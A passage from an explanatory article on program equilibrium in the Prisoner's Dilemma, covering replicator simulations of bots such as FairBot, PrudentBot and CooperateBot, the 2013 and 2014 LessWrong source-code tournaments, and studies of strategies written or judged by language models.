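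CooperateBot can survive because the programs that exploit it disappear first. Once only the three cooperators remain, they all earn 3 and their shares stop changing. They differ in how well they resist newcomers. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can all invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs earns more than 3 against FairBot.

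### Other lists and assumptions

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other lists, and then with the opposite assumption about proof lengths.

| Programs | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The original eight | 100% |
| Seven, without CUPOD | 100% |
| Ten, with DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot added | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with CIMCIC and DIMDID also added | 100% |
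| The original eight, if the proofs fit within k | 95.9% |

In the ten-program version, FairBot earns 3 less than DefectBot against DupocTrollBot, which targets FairBot's exact text. This can make FairBot very rare before DupocTrollBot dies out. FairBot then recovers slowly, because it does better than DefectBot only when it meets another FairBot. If its share of the population is f, its lead over DefectBot is 2f. Starting from a share of one in a billion, it would need about 500 million units of time to become common. The longest simulations ran for a billion units, and 23 populations were still at full defection at the end.

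Adding CIMCIC solves this problem. It acts like FairBot against all of the original eight, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise its text and cooperates with it. CIMCIC defects against DupocTrollBot and earns 4, as much as DefectBot does. The twelve-program list is also the only one with a compatible pair of different programs, FairBot and CIMCIC, and both survived in every run. Full cooperation no longer depends on FairBot, since two CIMCICs are an equilibrium without it.

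If the proofs fit within k, FairBot and EBot cooperate with each other, as do FairBot and DBot. Two more partially cooperative equilibria appear, but no population reached them. The 4.1% of populations that didn't reach full cooperation were still at full defection after a billion units of time.

The payoffs in Duclaux and colleagues' paper imply that the fully cooperative group shrinks under this assumption, although the paper describes it as unchanged. EBot now earns 4 against CooperateBot and 3 against FairBot, so it earns more than 3 against any mixture of the two. The mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 FairBot is therefore no longer an equilibrium. CooperateBot can survive only alongside TitForTatBot, against which EBot earns 0, and can be at most three times as common as TitForTatBot. FairBot's minimum share is still 1/9.

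Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that see only a noisy signal of their opponent. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, and cooperates if the probabilities of those it would cooperate with add up to at least α. The signal's quality runs from 0, when it reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the opponent exactly. In one version, programs that behave alike are harder to tell apart. When α is 0.8 in this version, every equilibrium is full defection at a quality of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. This threshold is 0.14 when α is 0.5 and rises to 1 when α is 1. In another version, programs with similar code are harder to tell apart, and the thresholds range from 0.07 to 1. These results again assume that FairBot's proofs don't fit within k. If they do, there is no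 single threshold.

### PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot

Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs themselves, and none of their lists includes PrudentBot or the ε-grounded FairBot. Adding either one would change the results. Duclaux and colleagues argue that a much larger list is unnecessary because adding a program that always does worse than some other program leaves the equilibria unchanged, but neither of these two programs always does worse than another.

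If the proofs it needs don't fit within k, the single-budget PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs for which its actions have been worked out, including its own copy. The version that uses PA+1 for its second check cooperates with FairBot and would limit CooperateBot's share of the population. It earns 4 against CooperateBot, 3 against FairBot and 1 against TitForTatBot. CooperateBot could then be at most twice as common as TitForTatBot, and its largest possible share in a mixture with TitForTatBot and FairBot would fall from 2/3 to 4/7.

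PrudentBot and TitForTatBot each cooperate with FairBot but not with each other. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then finds no proof that TitForTatBot will cooperate, so it defects too. In a population of these three programs, FairBot earns 3 against everyone, while the other two each earn 2 less than that when they meet. Both become less common, and the rarer one declines faster. The population reaches full cooperation only as one of the two dies out.

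The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with all three programs that survived in the original study. But it has more trouble than FairBot spreading when it is rare among DefectBots. With ε = 0.1, it earns 0.9 against DefectBot, less than the 1 that DefectBots earn from each other, so it spreads only if its share of the population is above about 5.6%. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.5%.

In a population containing only the four programs in Oesterheld's theorem, with suitable values of ε and θ, selection would not favour any of them, because they all earn 3 in every match.

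### Tournaments

Programs written for a contest are a harder test, because no one person designs the whole set. EBot, DBot and OBot come from the 2013 LessWrong tournament run by Alex Mennen, a one-shot game in which each program could read its opponent's source code. The rules, posted as *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that uses TitForTatBot's rule.

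*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner, with 39 points, was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Luck played a large part in their ranking. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner averaged about 35 points and came third, and the other two dropped to sixth and seventh.

The two programs with the highest averages in the rerun hardly ever cooperated. One, by Quinn, defected in the original tournament against everyone except three programs that always cooperated. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that opponents trying to simulate it would run out of time. The other, by selbram, was a simulator that first checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own source code. Its author had expected many similar simulators and a lot of mutual cooperation, but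 in the original tournament the program always defected. A commenter found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with DefectBot.

Different designs therefore rarely had the chance to reward each other for cooperating. Programs didn't play their own copies either, so a program that cooperated only with its own kind gained nothing. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that entrants in an early tournament had mostly thought about superficial features of the code. One 2013 entry cooperated with selbram's program because that program's text contained the word "quine".

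The 2014 tournament used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which programs could simulate their opponents but not read their code, which ruled out CliqueBot, for example. The organiser accepted in the discussion of *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* that this was not really a program game. In trial runs described in that thread, several different programs usually rose to the top and tied, each cooperating if its opponent did.

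The tournament had a similar result. Eleven programs entered, and 963 of 1,000 runs ended with the same three finalists. All three simulated their opponents, and two used the simulation to check whether a defection would be punished, generally cooperating if it would be. The high scorers nearly always cooperated with each other, apart from some defections near the end of a match. But they could also respond to their opponents' earlier moves, which is impossible in the one-shot game.

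### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pair of agents played ten matches, and after each match both agents saw the other's program and wrote a new one.

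The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match. Later programs mostly responded to the opponent's moves instead, using variants of tit for tat. All three kinds of agent generally earned most when paired with the cooperative agents, which were told not to exploit anyone. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. In a replicator model, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. However, the model compares agents with different instructions, and each agent wrote many programs, so it doesn't show which program designs cooperated.

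In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models to read 239 strategies and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. TitForTatBot applies the same test, but by running the program instead of reading it. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. A program that relied on such a model could tolerate changes in its opponent's text that would make CliqueBot defect, but it would sometimes cooperate with a defector.

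Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English and had a language model decide what each strategy would do after reading the other. Each pair plays twice, with each player deciding once whether to share a sum of money or keep all of it. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping it is better for the player who decides, but both do better if both share.

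Seven of the nine strategies based their decision on the other player's strategy. Five of these cooperated with each other in every pairing, although their rules differed. For example, one cooperated with any player that would cooperate with it, and another cooperated if copies of the other player's strategy would cooperate with each other.

The remaining two, called Chivalry and Cooperation coalition, refused to share with each other. Chivalry treats other players as they would treat someone who always shares, which is TitForTatBot's rule. Cooperation coalition refuses to share with players who always share, because those players share even with those who never do. Each punishes the other for how it treats players who always share, just as TitForTatBot and PrudentBot defect against each other because they treat CooperateBot differently.
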